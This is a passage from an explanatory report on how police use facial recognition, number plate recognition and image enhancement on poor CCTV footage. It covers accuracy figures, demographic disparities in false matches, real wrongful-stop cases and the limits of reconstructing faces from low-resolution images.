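The detectives first choose a still to identify the robber. His track on one camera may contain several hundred frames, and the best one usually shows his face large, sharp, evenly lit and turned towards the camera. They should also crop other people out of it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind the Police National Database, mentions pictures in which a small face in the background caused a false match.

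The software then aligns the face by finding landmarks such as the eyes, and rotating and resizing the picture to put them in standard positions. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) tested three open-source systems that work on aligned pictures of 112 by 112 pixels. In the usual alignment, the eyes in a picture of that size are about 35 pixels apart. The robber's eyes are 7.6 pixels apart on the camera opposite the shop, so the software enlarges his face more than four times without adding any detail. If the software cannot find his eyes, an operator can mark them by hand.

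A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, as in re-identification. In these three systems, the embedding is a list of 512 numbers.

The software compares the robber's embedding with the embedding of every photograph in the gallery. The three systems measure how alike two embeddings are by their cosine similarity:

similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

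Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The CCTV still of the robber gives (0.6, 0.8), one custody photograph gives (0.8, 0.6) and another gives (1, 0). All three have a length of 1, so the first custody photograph scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the second scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Commercial products use their own scales, so a score of 0.9 in one may mean something different in another.

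The software sorts the photographs by score and returns the highest-scoring ones as a candidate list. Police can limit the length of the list, set a minimum score, or both. An operator then checks the candidates by eye.

### Why a search can return only strangers

If police have never arrested the robber, his photograph is not in the gallery. Without a threshold, the software still returns the faces most similar to his, all of which belong to other people. Among 19 million photographs, some of these strangers will probably look a lot like him.

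Testers therefore use two measures, one for people who are in the gallery and one for people who are not:

True positive identification rate (TPIR) = searches that return the right person / all searches for people in the gallery

False positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches that return anyone above the threshold / all searches for people not in the gallery

Neither the TPIR nor the FPIR means much without the other, because software with no threshold can have a TPIR of almost 100 per cent and an FPIR of 100 per cent. Both rates also depend on the size of the gallery, since a larger gallery contains more strangers who could score highly.

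### How the police software performed on good photographs

The National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software police use on the national database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. Some photographs imitated custody pictures, and others were selfies or were taken with smartphones or ordinary cameras. The gallery contained about 180,000 photographs, nearly all of them real custody pictures from the Metropolitan Police.

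The testers ran 3,513 "mated" searches, in which the gallery included another photograph of the same volunteer. With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 searches and second in two. In the remaining search, the software could not process the probe image. The testers also ran 3,914 "non-mated" searches, in which they left the volunteer's photograph out of the gallery, so any result was false.

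The table gives the two rates at each threshold. The last two columns apply them to an invented batch of 1,000 searches in which 100 of the people are in the gallery and 900 are not.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Searches that find the right person | Searches that return only strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% | 100 | 900 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 100 | 293 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 100 | 118 |
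| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 99 | 24 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 97 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 92 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the software finds nearly everyone who is in the gallery, but about three-quarters of the searches that produce any matches produce only false ones. At 0.90, it returns no false matches but misses eight of the 100 people it could have found.

These thresholds may work less well on the real database, which has about 105 times as many photographs. If each photograph had the same independent chance of a false match, the FPIR of 0.2 per cent at 0.85 would rise to about 19 per cent. This is a rough guide, because some faces produce far more false matches than others. Bhatta and colleagues also note that some commercial products do not search a gallery in this simple way.

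The probe images were much better than most CCTV stills. They had about 200 pixels between the eyes, 26 times as many as the robber's face on the camera opposite the shop. The photographers retook pictures that were out of focus or blurred by movement, and even the selfies had to be sharp and show the whole face. The volunteers' gallery photographs came from the same round of data collection in 2022 as the probe images, whereas a suspect's custody photograph may be decades old. The test shows that the software can match good photographs almost perfectly, but it did not measure how often the software would identify a man from a dark, blurred still.

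### Who appears in the false results

At a threshold of 0.80, false results were much more common in searches for some groups than for others. The table shows how many of 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery would return at least one stranger.

| Person in the probe image | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 27 | 38 | 15 |
| Asian | 40 | 30 | 53 |
| Black | 55 | 99 | 4 |
| White | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

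Searches for Black women returned strangers about one time in ten, but searches for white men almost never did. Searches for people under 42 returned between 22 and 52 false results per 1,000, compared with one per 1,000 for older people.

The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The volunteers included 60 Black women, and the standard error for their rate is 26 per 1,000, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 150 per 1,000. The differences between Black men and women and between white people and the other two groups were statistically significant, but the difference between Asian men and women was not.

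A false match directly harms someone in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the still. Most of the wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the still, so police searching for a Black woman are more likely to be shown other, innocent Black women.

Raising the threshold reduces this harm but creates a different disparity, in how often the software finds people who are in the gallery. At 0.90, the software gave no false results for any group and found 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people.

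The mix of people in the stills also affects who appears among the false candidates. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the results if the stills matched arrest figures for the three ethnic groups, in which 69 per cent of those arrested were white men and 1 per cent were Black women. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 29 per cent of the false candidates at the top of the list and Black women 9 per cent, about nine times Black women's share of the searches.

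That estimate is still based on the test's gallery, which had about 30,000 photographs of each sex from each ethnic group. If the mix of people in the national database matches the arrest figures, it has about 13 million photographs of white men, more than 400 times as many as the test, and about 190,000 of Black women, six times as many. False results would then increase most in searches for white men, so the gap in real searches could be smaller than the table suggests.

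Other software has shown similar patterns. Bhatta and colleagues tested their three systems on American police photographs of Black and white people. The gap between scores for the right person and scores for strangers was widest for Black men and narrowest for Black women. Giving each group the same number of people and photographs reduced the differences between groups but did not remove them. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which false positive rates differed between groups by up to ten or a hundred times.

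### What the Home Office said

The Home Office reported that, at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person was in the gallery. It did not state the setting, or mention in the same passage that the test used sharp photographs. In the published results, that rate reached 99 per cent only with a threshold of 0.80 or lower, or with none. At those settings, at least 27 in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery returned the wrong person.

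The Home Office acknowledged that, "in a limited set of circumstances", the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its search results. It said that police had reissued their training and guidance, and that no decision is based on the software alone. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches.

The government has bought replacement software from Idemia for a new national face-matching service. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the National Physical Laboratory's test reports that some settings give high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. But it gives no error rates and does not identify the settings, so the claim is hard to assess. At the 0.85 setting, the old software also showed no significant difference between groups in false results, but there were very few of them. The new software should be judged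 by how it performs at the setting police choose and on the stills they have. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test it operationally early in 2026.

### What blur, low resolution and sunglasses do

Researchers have measured the effect of poor image quality by degrading good photographs in controlled steps. Bhatta and colleagues used MORPH, which contains about 127,000 American police photographs of 26,400 people. They took each person's most recent picture as the probe image and kept the older ones in the gallery. They blurred the probe images at five strengths and, separately, shrank them from 224 by 224 pixels to as little as 28 by 28.

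They counted an error when a stranger scored higher than the right person. They call the rate of these errors FPIR, but unlike the National Physical Laboratory's measure, it covers searches for people who are in the gallery. It therefore doesn't show how often a search for someone outside the gallery returns a stranger.

Very few searches with the original pictures ranked a stranger first. In searches for women, this happened more than 1 per cent of the time at the strongest blur and more than 10 per cent of the time at 28 by 28 pixels. If the researchers used the usual alignment, faces of that size have about 9 pixels between the eyes, slightly more than the robber's. Searches for men produced fewer errors, and at these levels of blur and resolution the gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between Black and white people.

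Blur and low resolution mainly lowered the right person's score and had little effect on strangers' scores. As the picture gets worse, the right person's score therefore gets closer to the strangers' scores and eventually falls below some of them. A threshold that worked well on good photographs will then reject correct matches, and lowering it produces more false matches.

Tian and colleagues studied the effect of sunglasses, which a robber can wear deliberately. They used an app to add dark glasses to 15,088 photographs of white men and women, so each original and its edited copy differed only around the eyes. They then combined the sunglasses with either blur or a reduction to 37 by 37 pixels, each chosen because it impaired recognition about as much as the sunglasses did.

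The table shows how often AdaFace, one of the two systems tested, ranked a stranger first for the 575 women and 575 men in the test.

| Change to the probe image | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses | 0.5% | 0% |
| Blur | 0.2% | 0% |
| Low resolution | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses and blur | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 3.3% | 0.9% |

One kind of damage alone had almost no effect on who came first, but sunglasses and blur together caused errors for 26 of the 575 women, because their effects on the scores roughly added up. For women, sunglasses and blur each reduced the right person's lead over the best-scoring stranger by about 0.19, and both together reduced it by about 0.37. If a woman's own photograph led by 0.30, it would still come first with either sunglasses or blur, but with both, a stranger's photograph would score higher.

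A CCTV still often has more than two of these problems at once, along with a turned head, bad light and compression. The gallery in this test also had only just over a thousand people, so a search of millions of photographs would probably produce more errors. But the results counted only whether the right person was ranked first, and an operator who looks further down the list might still find them.

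Some of the damage can be reversed. When the researchers also added sunglasses to every picture in the gallery, they recovered between 28 and 38 per cent of the lost lead. In a separate experiment, they trained the software on a set in which 23 per cent of the pictures showed people wearing sunglasses. This cut the error rate for women by 43 per cent compared with a training set without sunglasses, and removed the errors for men.

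### How well software matches real surveillance faces

Software matches good photographs well, even in very large galleries. Tian and colleagues quote another 2019 NIST report, which found that the best systems failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1 per cent of searches in galleries of 12 million people. NIST also warned that accuracy would fall for pictures taken without a proper photographic setting or quality checks.

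Tests on surveillance faces give much lower figures. *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) describes a network designed for low-resolution faces and reports results on three collections. TinyFace contains low-resolution pictures of about 5,100 people. IJB-S contains surveillance video of 202 people, and in this test the software had to match one surveillance video with another. In BRIAR, it had to match long-range video clips with good photographs of 615 people, which is closer to a search of custody pictures.

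*Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (Dilaver and Riggan, 2026) compares several methods on SurvFace, where both the probe images and the gallery are poor surveillance pictures. The SurvFace row gives the results for one of these methods, and the other rows are for FaceMoE.

| Collection | Right person first | TPIR at a fixed FPIR |
|---|---|---|
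| TinyFace | 76% | Not measured |
| BRIAR | 73% | Not measured |
| IJB-S | 45% | 15% at an FPIR of 1% |
| SurvFace | 20% | 7% at an FPIR of 10% |

The last column is more useful for police because it allows for people who are not in the gallery. On IJB-S, the right person came first in 45 per cent of searches. But when the researchers set the threshold high enough to limit false results to 1 per cent of searches for people outside the gallery, the software found only 15 per cent of those inside it. Most of the correct matches scored too low to be distinguished from strangers.

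The galleries in BRIAR and IJB-S also contained only a few hundred people, while police search millions of photographs. However, custody photographs are much better than the gallery pictures in IJB-S and SurvFace, which should make a police search easier. BRIAR's clips provide many frames of each person, which give the software more information than the single still image a detective might submit. Because of these differences, no single figure in the table can be used to predict the results of a police search, but all of them are far below 99 per cent.

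Progress has been fairly steady but modest. The best earlier method Narayan and Patel list for IJB-S, from 2025, put the right person first in 38 per cent of searches. Training software on poor pictures does not always help, because a network can lose what it learned from good ones. When Narayan and Patel retrained one ordinary system on TinyFace's training pictures, its accuracy on TinyFace fell from 72.7 to 71.3 per cent. Their own network has several specialised parts and uses only some of them for each area of the face, so that retraining changes some parts and leaves others mostly intact.

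### Checking whether a face is worth searching

Police could avoid some false results by rejecting unsuitable stills before searching with them. Bhatta and colleagues suggest measuring a still's blur and resolution, which software can do easily. But how clear a picture looks to a person may not show whether it is good enough for a particular network.

Tu and colleagues instead trained software to predict whether a given network will recognise a face. They began with pictures of people whose identities they knew, and averaged the embeddings of each person's gallery pictures to get a central point for that person. They then calculated a margin for every picture:

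margin = similarity to the right person's centre − similarity to the nearest other person's centre

A frame's margin is its score against the right person minus its score against the most similar stranger. If those scores are 0.50 and 0.42, the margin is 0.08 and the network would choose the right person, but if they are 0.38 and 0.42, the margin is −0.04 and it would choose the stranger. In a real case nobody knows who the right person is, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate the margin from the picture alone.

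They used these estimates on BRIAR to discard frames with a predicted margin of zero or less and give more weight to the best of the remaining frames. The test was verification, in which the software checks whether two sets of pictures show the same person, rather than a database search. They set the threshold so that the software would wrongly accept one in a million pairs of different people. With a public face-matching network, the share of same-person pairs accepted rose from 8.5 per cent when every frame counted equally to 59.8 per cent. With a network trained on BRIAR footage, it rose from 75 to 89 per cent.

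The size of the first gain suggests that averaging bad frames with good ones makes results much worse. A detective choosing stills should therefore prefer a few good frames to many poor ones. But the predictions are specific to one network, so police would need a version made for their own software. The predictions are also imperfect, and rejecting every frame below the cut-off can leave nothing to search with. This happened to some tracks in the researchers' tests on security video, which relied mainly on bodies, and it made the overall results slightly worse.

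Even a perfect check of this kind could not prevent every false result, because the right person's photograph may not be in the gallery. The check estimates only whether the software would rank that photograph above a stranger's.

### How many police searches produce a lead

The best published evidence on real searches comes from Scotland. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) found that almost 98 per cent of Police Scotland's searches in 2023–24 produced no match. That figure combines searches of two databases with different purposes.

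| Database | Searches | Matches | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police National Database | 3,813 | 57 | 1.5% |
| Child Abuse Image Database | 193 | 24 | 12.4% |
| Both | 4,006 | 81 | 2.0% |

Police mainly use the Child Abuse Image Database to identify and group children and suspects in pictures from seized devices. The relevant figure here is for searches of custody photographs, 98.5 per cent of which found no match.

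According to the review's summary, these searches failed to produce "any potential matches", but the 98.5 per cent figure is calculated from the number of "positive matches/leads". The figure therefore probably includes many searches in which the software returned candidates and the operator rejected them all.

A low success rate does not by itself show that the software is inaccurate, because it depends on three things:

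success rate = share of suspects in the gallery × share of those the software finds × share of those the operator recognises

If 15 per cent of suspects are in the gallery, the software finds 20 per cent of them from poor stills, and the operator recognises half of those, the success rate is 1.5 per cent. The rate would be the same if only 1.5 per cent of suspects were in the gallery and the software and operator found them all. Better software could greatly raise the rate in the first case, but it would make no difference in the second.

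Several Scottish practices may lower the rate. When someone is not convicted, Police Scotland removes its photographs of them from the national database unless they have other convictions, so fewer Scottish suspects can be found there. Many of the force's custody photographs have low resolution. The system also does not keep unmatched stills for later searches, so if the robber is arrested for the first time next month, his custody photograph will not be matched to the still from this robbery unless an officer repeats the search.

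The count of 57 may also be too low, because Police Scotland does not track how many searches produce a match or what happens afterwards. Other British forces may have quite different success rates, but the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner compares Police Scotland with three of them only by the number of searches. The Metropolitan Police made the most, with 31,078 in the same year.

The Commissioner concluded that the technology had limited effectiveness overall but could be valuable in some serious cases. In one, a customer hit a door steward over the head with a bottle. The steward did not know the man, who lived in north-west England, but a CCTV still matched a custody photograph from another force. The steward then picked him out from a set of 12 pictures. In another case, a man sexually assaulted a tourist in Glasgow and later sent her messages. Police searched with his profile picture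 from the messaging app, which matched a custody photograph taken 27 years earlier.

Such matches may justify many unsuccessful searches if each search takes little time and operators reliably reject images of the wrong people. Police Scotland had no figures for false matches, so it could not show whether operators do so.

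## Reading number plates and identifying vehicles

A face search can identify a robber only if police have photographed him before. If he drove away, the number plate may still lead police to him, because they can look up the registered keeper of almost any vehicle. But the plate identifies only the vehicle, and the keeper may have lent or sold it.

### From a picture to a plate number

Suppose a white van with the plate BD51 SMR pulls away near the shop just after the robbery. Number plate recognition software usually finds the van first, then finds the plate within that part of the image and locates its four corners. If the plate looks slanted because the camera is off to one side, the software stretches it back into a rectangle, which straightens the characters but adds no detail. From 60 degrees to one side, a plate is only half as many pixels wide as it is from straight ahead.

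Next, the software reads the characters. Older programs split the image of the plate into single characters and classify each one. Newer ones usually process the whole image at once and give every letter and digit a score for each position. The first character of the van's plate might score 0.6 as B, 0.3 as 8 and 0.1 as R.

The software can then check the result against the plate format. British plates issued since 2001 normally have two letters, two digits and three letters, so an 8 in first place must be wrong. *PatrolVision* (2025) describes software for Singapore's plates that replaces such characters with look-alikes, turning 8 into B and 3 or 5 into S. This doesn't help when the software confuses two letters, since both readings fit the format. Replacing characters can also make a wrong reading look convincing. If the software misreads a blurred B as 3, then changes the 3 to S, it produces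 a valid plate belonging to somebody else.

### Plate cameras and ordinary CCTV

A dedicated plate camera covers little more than one lane. If its picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 3.5 metres, a British plate 52 centimetres wide is 285 pixels across, and a typical character is 27. An infrared lamp beside the lens lights the plate, whose reflective surface sends the light straight back, so the dark characters stand out. The camera can then use a very short exposure, such as a thousandth of a second, in which a van at 30 miles per hour moves only 1.3 centimetres.

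On the camera opposite the shop, the same plate is 62 pixels wide and each character is about 6 pixels wide, with strokes less than 2 pixels thick. At twice the distance, a character is 3 pixels wide, too few to distinguish the straight left side of a B from the curved left side of an 8. At night, with an exposure of a twenty-fifth of a second, a van travelling at 30 miles per hour would move 54 centimetres during the exposure, more than the width of its plate. The best frame is probably one from before the van pulled away.

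Infrared can make plates harder to read on ordinary CCTV, because an exposure that suits a dark street can turn a reflective plate plain white. Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, left night footage out of their test because infrared had often made plates too bright or too dark to read, even close to the camera.

*City Sentinel* (2026) describes a prototype surveillance system that reads 85.7 per cent of characters correctly in normal light, and fewer when vehicles exceed about 30 kilometres per hour or the camera is more than 30 degrees to one side. If the errors are independent, the system reads a seven-character plate correctly only about a third of the time (0.857⁷ = 0.34), so the paper's claim that this is accurate enough for investigations is generous.

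### How well software reads poor plates

Nascimento and colleagues filmed vehicles on a Brazilian road and saved five images of each plate from far away and five from close up. The distant images were typically 35 or 49 pixels wide, depending on the camera's resolution, so each character was 5 to 7 pixels wide. Plate-reading software read every character correctly on 85.2 per cent of plates from a close image and 2.2 per cent from a distant one. When other software first enlarged and sharpened the distant image, the figure rose to 29.9 per cent.

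The same research group then helped run a competition with a larger set of images, including some taken at night and in rain. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 99 teams, which had to read 3,000 plates using five distant images per plate. The winning team read 82.1 per cent perfectly, and the average was 61.3 per cent. On earlier footage of the same resolution, Nascimento and colleagues' best method had managed 61.4 per cent with five images, so the best software seems to have improved quickly.

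Sharpening the images first was not essential, since the third-placed team read 80.2 per cent of the plates without it. The earlier figure of 2.2 per cent is therefore probably due in part to a program that was poorly prepared for bad images.

Police should expect lower accuracy from an unfamiliar camera. The teams trained and tested their software on images from the same camera, and every plate followed one of two known formats. Even so, the winning software misread 536 of the 3,000 plates. Its confidence scores were also a weak guide to its errors, averaging only 6.7 percentage points lower for wrong readings than for right ones. The 17th-placed software read fewer plates correctly, 77.3 per cent, but its gap was 22.8 points. An investigator might reasonably prefer it, because its scores better indicate which readings to doubt.

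Information about how heavily an image was compressed can also help a network read number plates. In *Forensic License Plate Recognition with Compression-Informed Transformers*, Moussa, Maier and colleagues (2022) gave their network this information as an input, which raised accuracy by up to 8.9 percentage points on the worst images. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the work.

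### Which characters software confuses

Most errors involve characters with similar outlines. *Efficient License Plate Recognition via Pseudo-Labeled Supervision with Grounding DINO and YOLOv8* (2025) found confusion between O and 0 and between B and 8 in one set of plates, and between I and 1, J and U, and D and O in another. In *Benchmarking Algorithms for Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2022), software wrongly reported 0 more often than any other character. British plates use the same shape for O and 0, and for I and 1, so only their position on the plate distinguishes them.

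Low resolution causes other mistakes. In Nascimento and colleagues' examples, sharpening software turned a W into a K, an M into an H, and a B into something like an R or an H. Glare can also add or hide a stroke. *LPTR-AFLNet* (2025) shows white characters merging with a bright background, so the software read a J as 0 and a 0 as Q.

### How much several frames help

Voting can correct mistakes that differ from frame to frame. In this invented example, the software misreads the van's plate in all five frames.

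| Frame | Reading | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BD51 SHR | M read as H |
| 2 | BO51 SMR | D read as O |
| 3 | HD51 SMR | B read as H |
| 4 | BD51 SMB | R read as B |
| 5 | BD57 SMR | 1 read as 7 |
| Vote | BD51 SMR | None |

The software takes the most common character in each position and gets the right plate, even though it read no single frame correctly. The competition's winner instead added up each character's scores from all five frames, so a frame where 8 scores slightly higher than B counts for less than one where B scores much higher.

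Combining real frames helps less than this example suggests. Voting on three of Nascimento and colleagues' sharpened images raised accuracy from 29.9 to 37.8 per cent, and voting on five raised it to 42.3 per cent. Five frames would have given about 80 per cent if all had been equally good and their errors independent. But the extra frames came from further away, and dirt or bad light usually affects every frame.

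An incomplete reading can still be useful. With five frames, the software got at least five of the seven characters right for 86.9 per cent of plates. If officers know which two letters are doubtful, and 24 letters are possible in each place, they have 576 plates to consider. If they know that up to two characters are wrong but not which ones, they have about 7,600. They can then narrow the list by vehicle type and colour, for example to white vans.

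Some software leaves doubtful characters blank. *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (2026) describes software entered in a challenge that supplies ten frames of each plate, some only 12 pixels wide. The software lines up the frames and merges them, then reads the merged picture alongside several of the originals. The challenge awards two points for a correct character and deducts one for a wrong character, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above a third. Police need to be more cautious, because a wrong character can point to someone else's vehicle, while a blank only widens the search.

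### Make, model and colour

Software can classify a vehicle even when its plate is unreadable. In *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition*, Lima, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) tested this on 24,945 images, nearly all from police surveillance cameras in the Brazilian state of Paraná. About a fifth were infrared images taken at night, and these accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors. The last two columns are estimates from those shares.

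| Feature | Correct overall | Error rate in infrared | Error rate in other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type, such as car or van | 96.1% | 7% | 3% |
| Make | 94.4% | 14% | 3% |
| Model | 90.9% | 18% | 7% |
| Number plate | 98.0% | 4% | 1% |

The plate results are so good because a person could read almost all the plates the researchers kept. The software is much less accurate at identifying a vehicle's make at night because it relies mainly on the badge, which is small and loses contrast in infrared. It recognises the model from features such as the headlights, which glare can hide. To identify the vehicle's type, it relies more on the overall shape, which is easier to see in the dark.

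The software correctly identified all four of type, make, model and colour for 80.2 per cent of vehicles. Vans can be especially difficult because manufacturers sometimes sell nearly identical models under different names. In rear views, the software mistook a Peugeot Boxer for a Fiat Ducato and a Ducato for a Boxer, so detectives looking for either should search for both.

Colour seems easier, but the headline accuracy overstates how well the software recognises it. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (Orrú, Foggiatto and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6 per cent accuracy on the same police images, but for a quarter of them the correct answer was "unknown", mainly because they were infrared or showed motorcycles. Accuracy was lower, at 79.7 per cent, when each colour category counted equally, because the software had few examples of rare colours. The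 collection had 7,381 images of white vehicles and 34 of brown ones. Poor accuracy on rare colours is a problem for police because those colours narrow a search most.

The software often mistook silver for white and grey for black. Two reviewers examined 785 of its mistakes and agreed that in 58.5 per cent of them the picture didn't show the colour clearly enough for anyone to be sure. A search for a white van should therefore include silver vans.

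None of these studies tested distinguishing marks. A roof rack changes the van's outline and may remain visible at night. A dent shows up mainly through shadows, which a lamp beside the lens tends to remove. A sticker can disappear in infrared if it reflects about as much as the paint around it.

Police can also use the vehicle's appearance to check its plate. If BD51 SMR is registered to a red hatchback but appears on a white van, the plate is false or the software has misread it. Lima and colleagues' software correctly described every feature of 68.4 per cent of the vehicles whose plates it had misread, but got at least one feature wrong for 18.9 per cent of those whose plates it had read correctly. At those rates, if it misread 20 plates out of 1,000, it would describe about 14 of those 20 vehicles correctly and raise about 185 false alarms over correctly read plates. An officer therefore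 has to look at the picture before deciding whether the plate reading or the description is wrong.

### How a small error rate produces thousands of wrong plates

If a network of plate cameras makes a million readings a day and 0.5 per cent are wrong, it produces 5,000 wrong readings a day. Most do no immediate harm because they don't match anything on the police list of wanted vehicles, often called a hotlist. If one in 1,000 of these wrong readings does match, the network produces five false alerts a day.

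If 50 vehicles on the list pass the cameras that day, police receive about 55 alerts, of which 9 per cent are false. With a misread rate of 2 per cent, the cameras would misread 20,000 plates and produce 20 false alerts, or 29 per cent of the total. These figures are invented, but as in a search for a person, even a low error rate can make a sizeable share of alerts false because so few of the passing vehicles are wanted.

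A misread can also make a search of old records miss the right vehicle. If one camera recorded the robber's van, BD51 SMR, as BO51 SMR, a search for the correct plate will not find that sighting.

### When the plate is right but the suspicion is wrong

An alert can be wrong even when the software reads every character correctly.

| Problem | Is the reading correct? | How police could discover it |
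|---|---|---|
| Misread plate | No | Compare the text with the picture |
| Outdated or mistaken list | Yes | Ask the force that made the entry |
| Cloned plate, copied from another vehicle | Yes | Look for sightings too far apart for one vehicle |
| Same number from another US state | Yes, but the state is wrong or missing | Check the state on the plate |

Checking a vehicle against its official record may not reveal a cloned plate, because a criminal can copy the plate from another vehicle of the same make and colour.

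The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm in the United States, found at least 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023, in which plate reader errors affected innocent people. It searched news reports and court records, so it will have missed cases that appeared in neither. The number of correct stops is unknown, so the count doesn't give an error rate.

In February 2026, a Flock Safety camera misread the plate of an SUV in Sherwood, Arkansas. Officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back, and realised the mistake several minutes later. Checking the SUV's plate against the camera's alert beforehand could have prevented the stop.

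In 2018, officers in California held Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint after a number plate reader flagged their car as stolen, according to CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*. *Privacy advocate held at gunpoint after license plate reader database mistake* reports that the car was a rental and that Hofer's lawsuit blamed a database error. The mistake appears to have been in the list of stolen cars, and if the plate really was on that list, more accurate reading would not have helped.

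Lindsay Isaacs, a 23-year-old in Florida, spent 13 days in jail over a fatal hit-and-run that happened miles from where she was. Slashdot's *Flock Blamed for Wrongful 13-Day Imprisonment and a Police Stalking Incident* (2026) carries an account in which a Flock camera misidentified her Dodge Durango. But Woodard (2026), in *Woman Spends 86 Hours In Solitary Confinement Due To Flock Cameras*, reports that the Florida Highway Patrol confused her car with another of a different colour. She faced eight felony charges, including vehicular homicide, and spent 86 hours in solitary confinement.

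Misreads may cause only a minority of these cases. *Enduring Indignity* (Unruh, 2026) lists eight from the Institute for Justice's review, and only one involved a misread plate. In three, officers had put the wrong plate on a hotlist. In three more, they had picked out the wrong car or misinterpreted the camera's records. In the eighth, the data linked a suspect's vehicle to his innocent father.

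Flock Safety says its alerts are only investigative leads, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Flock Camera Alerts Lead to Armed Stops of Innocent Drivers* (2026). But the newspaper reports that body camera footage shows officers treating alerts as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States, and sometimes ignoring evidence at the scene that they had stopped the wrong car.

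## Software that sharpens or reconstructs poor images

Plate readers, face searches and reviewing officers all do better with clearer pictures, so police often try to improve poor ones. People use "enhancement" to mean both bringing out detail that the camera recorded and adding detail that was never in the recording. A picture with added detail can look much better but show the wrong face.

### Methods that use only the recording

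Brightening multiplies every pixel's value by the same number. If a robber's cap has a value of 4 and his hair a value of 6, on a scale from 0 to 255, multiplying by 20 gives 80 and 120, which makes the difference easy to see. Brightening also multiplies the noise, and it cannot separate two areas that the recorder stored with the same value.

Averaging several frames reduces random noise by the square root of the number of frames, so averaging 16 frames cuts it to a quarter. A jacket 5 per cent darker than the wall behind it disappears in 10 per cent noise but becomes visible when the noise falls to 2.5 per cent. If the person wearing it moves by a fraction of a pixel between frames, combining them can also recover some finer detail, because the pixels in each frame average slightly different patches of the person. The software has to align the person in every frame first. Frames in which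 the encoder merely copied the previous picture add no information.

Deblurring reverses a smear of known size and direction. Suppose movement made each recorded pixel the average of the true pixel and the one to its left. Three true values of 20, 60 and 40, next to a wall with a value of 20, are recorded as 20, 40 and 50. Starting from the wall, the software can work back to the true values:

2 × 20 − 20 = 20, then 2 × 40 − 20 = 60, then 2 × 50 − 60 = 40

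But if noise changes the recorded 40 to 41, the answers become 20, 62 and 38, so one unit of noise causes errors of two units in both the second and third pixels. A wrong guess about the blur can also create false edges.

Traditional software enlarges a picture by using a formula to fill the gaps between the original pixels. Between neighbouring pixels with values of 100 and 140, it might put one of 120. The picture becomes larger and smoother but no more detailed. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for American defence lawyers, Resch calls such methods transparent because the new pixels depend only on the original ones. Another examiner who applies the same formula gets the same picture.

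### Methods that fill in likely detail

Learned super-resolution gets its extra detail from other pictures. Developers shrink or damage sharp photographs and train a network to reproduce the sharp versions. After training on many faces, the network has learned that a dark smudge in a certain place is usually an eye, so it draws one. Generative restoration is designed to produce images that look like real photographs, so it adds crisp detail even where several versions of that detail are equally likely.

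Making a restored image look more realistic makes it less accurate. Suppose a missing pixel was either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Software that fills in 50 is always wrong by 50, a squared error of 2,500. Software that must produce a realistic image fills in 0 or 100. It is right half the time and has a squared error of 10,000 the other half, so its average is 5,000, twice as large. Resch describes a 2024 study that proved a related result for generative restoration in general. Uncertainty about the true scene increases as the pictures become more realistic, and perfect realism at least doubles it.

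### Why a reconstructed face cannot establish identity

When a camera records with too few pixels, different scenes can produce the same recording. For example, different blocks of four pixels can all shrink to a single pixel with a value of 120.

| What the block shows | Top row | Bottom row | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vertical edge | 40, 200 | 40, 200 | 120 |
| A horizontal edge | 40, 40 | 200, 200 | 120 |
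| A plain surface | 120, 120 | 120, 120 | 120 |

If a recording keeps only the average brightness of a block of four pixels, such as 120, no calculation can establish the four original values. With 256 shades of grey, almost 11 million different blocks average exactly 120.

On the camera opposite the shop, the robber's face is 19 pixels wide and about 25 tall, or 475 pixels in total. Enlarging it four times in each direction produces an image of 7,600 pixels. Each recorded pixel determines only the average of 16 new ones, so the software has to supply the remaining detail. Many different men's faces would shrink to the same 475 pixels. An examiner therefore cannot verify the reconstruction by shrinking it again, because all of those faces would match the recording.

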